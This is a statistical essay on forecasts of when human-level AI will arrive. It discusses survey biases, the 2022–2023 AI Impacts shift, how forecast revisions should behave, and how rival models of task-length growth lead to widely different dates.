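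Unequal response rates can pull a survey's overall median toward the groups that respond most. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The response rate was 65 percent among attendees of AGI conferences and 10 percent among members of a Greek AI association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Its median was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early.

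In that poll, though, answers varied much more within groups than between them. The groups' medians lay only ten years apart, while the standard deviation within each group was between 110 and 200 years. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few extreme answers can produce standard deviations that large. One answer of 3000 among 72 would by itself give a standard deviation of about 110 years. The recent panels show that differences between panels can be larger than differences among their members, but this poll shows that they aren't always.

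Researchers may not notice how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 671 people said how much their own expected date for human-level AI differed from that of the typical AI researcher. Only 10 percent answered "a lot". Yet among those asked for a number of years, the middle 70 percent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

### What revisions can reveal

A well-formed forecast should not move predictably in one direction. Someone who expects to give a lower probability or an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it now. For the probability p that an event happens by a fixed year, today's value should equal the average of tomorrow's possible values:

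today's p = expected value of tomorrow's p

A forecaster's probability can move in one direction most of the time, as long as rare, larger moves in the other direction balance the small ones. For example, a forecaster whose probability is 20 percent might expect a 90 percent chance that it will fall to 18 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will rise to 38 percent. The average is still 20 percent, since 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 38 = 20.

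Dates can drift later for the same reason. Suppose human-level AI has a constant 2.7 percent chance of arriving each year. The median date is then always about 25 years away, so it moves one year later every year until AI arrives, about 25 years before the latest median date. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever people make them. AI researchers in 2023 and LEAP's experts in 2026 both gave medians 24 years ahead. Forecasters may habitually choose comfortable round numbers, but the pattern does not by itself prove an error. The passage of time alone cannot justify moving a date earlier, however.

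The largest well-documented shift in forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. The date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for AI that can do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Although the second shift was larger in years, both shortened the remaining wait by about 34 percent. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks moved only 1.0 years earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

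Different people answered in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 survey drew on more publication venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues held much the same opinions as the full 2023 sample. With 461 answers in 2022, chance could typically have shifted the forecast date for AI doing every task by only about two years. The change between surveys was therefore probably real, but it was smaller than the 17-year gap between the answers of people asked for years and those of people asked for probabilities.

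It was also modest compared with the uncertainty that respondents had already expressed. In 2022 the pooled distribution reached 10 percent in 2029 and 50 percent in 2060, which implies a probability of about a third for 2047. A year later that probability was 50 percent. Well-formed revisions are uncorrelated, so the squared changes in a probability, added up until the answer is known, should average p(1 − p). Here that total is about 0.22, and one revision used

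(0.50 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.03

or about an eighth of the total in the first twentieth of the time to 2047. That is fast but not alarming, especially as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out between the surveys.

The forecast dates did not move steadily earlier across the surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved by one year, while the date for occupations moved 26 years further into the future. The first two surveys therefore gave little reason to predict which way the dates would move in the third.

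The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which, during 2027, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers was late 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, though they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

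The dates then became earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028, which again cut the remaining wait by about a third. Its August forecasts were slightly earlier still, and in November everyone who wrote the update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That moved Kokotajlo's forecast at least a year earlier, from a median of the end of 2028.

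The November revision was large compared with the project's stated uncertainty. Its main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of that size by November had been less than 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's version of their model. The real speedup may be smaller than estimated, since METR would not have been surprised by a total factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, but the model's range had probably been too narrow.

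Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways, and most of the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. If those figures exaggerate how much AI helps researchers, most of the dates will be too early, and readers won't be able to tell from the narrow spread between methods.

In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). This three-year shift was smaller than the researchers' 13 years, but it removed more than half of the remaining wait. Whether it was too large depends on how wide a range Sentinel had given around 2031. A three-year move would be ordinary if the standard deviation was five years, but if it was one year, the move would mean that the old range had been badly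 wrong.

Repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that forecasters had been too cautious. If the direction of each revision were a coin toss, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, and six in a row about 3 percent of the time. But revisions by different groups are not independent, because the groups read the same news. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved to earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues consider a stronger signal, but these methods also share much of their evidence.

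A run of revisions in the same direction cannot prove that forecasters ignored what they knew, because a series of surprises can produce the same pattern. If human-level AI does arrive early, even perfect forecasters will have had to move their dates earlier on balance. The revisions would reveal an error only if someone could have predicted their direction in advance. A run also does not show that the next revision will go the same way. Anyone who expected at the start of 2026 that the AI Futures Project would keep moving its dates later would have been wrong within months.

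### Rival models of progress

The strongest case for taking this disagreement seriously is that it comes from rival models of AI progress, one of which may be right. Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially when they have similar training, work in the same organisations, and use the same definitions and data. They trace this to disputes about whether current methods can reach human-level AI, how fast capabilities will then grow and how quickly the economy will change.

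*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that people strongly disagree about whether the length of task that AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. For example, two forecasters might agree that AI can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that this length now doubles every four months. One might expect the doubling time to stay constant, while the other expects each doubling to take 10 percent less time than the one before.

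| Task length needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 22 months |
| 100 working years | 56 months | 31 months |
| No limit | Never | 40 months |

Both forecasters accept the same measurements and would make nearly the same forecast for the next few months. Their dates for human-level AI can still differ by years, or by any amount if the job requires AI to handle tasks of any length. This is one reason AI Digest's respondents could be about equally accurate on benchmarks while disagreeing about the long run. Another is the dispute over what benchmarks show about real work.

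If forecasters disagree because they use rival models, the spread of their answers contains information that it would lack if they differed by chance. Suppose half of a panel believes a model that implies 2028, the other half believes one that implies 2050, and one of the models is right. The consensus is 2039, which will be wrong by 11 years whichever model is right, and 11 years is also the standard deviation of the panel's answers. Disagreement would be an excellent gauge of the consensus error, but the consensus would be a poor guide because its date is unlikely under both models. Something similar happened with the cost of training, where the known costs lay between Ajeya Cotra's high forecast and the superforecasters' low one.

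That argument depends on one of the models being right. In the existential risk tournament, experts and superforecasters were both too low on all four AI questions, so the outcomes lay outside the range between their forecasts. The share of people who believe a model is also not the probability that it is true. If nine tenths of a panel believe the 2050 model, the standard deviation of the answers falls from 11 years to 6.6, but that model is no more likely to be true. Organisers could produce the same change by inviting fewer people from AI Digest's mailing list. AI researchers' answers about every task also show no strong division, which suggests that many of them hold neither of two clear models.

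Recent results favour those who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. However, this is evidence about the speed of progress over a short period, and someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work could have expected many of these results.

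The AI Futures Project's new date offers a sharper test, because it is so close. Suppose a reader considers a fast and a slow model equally likely. The fast one gives a 70 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the slow one gives 5 percent. If it arrives, the fast model's probability rises to

0.70/(0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 93 percent

and if it does not, the probability falls to

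0.30/(0.30 + 0.95) = 24 percent

Lifland and colleagues also urge companies to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI. If companies do, a superhuman AI researcher may not arrive in 2027 under either model, and its absence would be weak evidence about which model is right.
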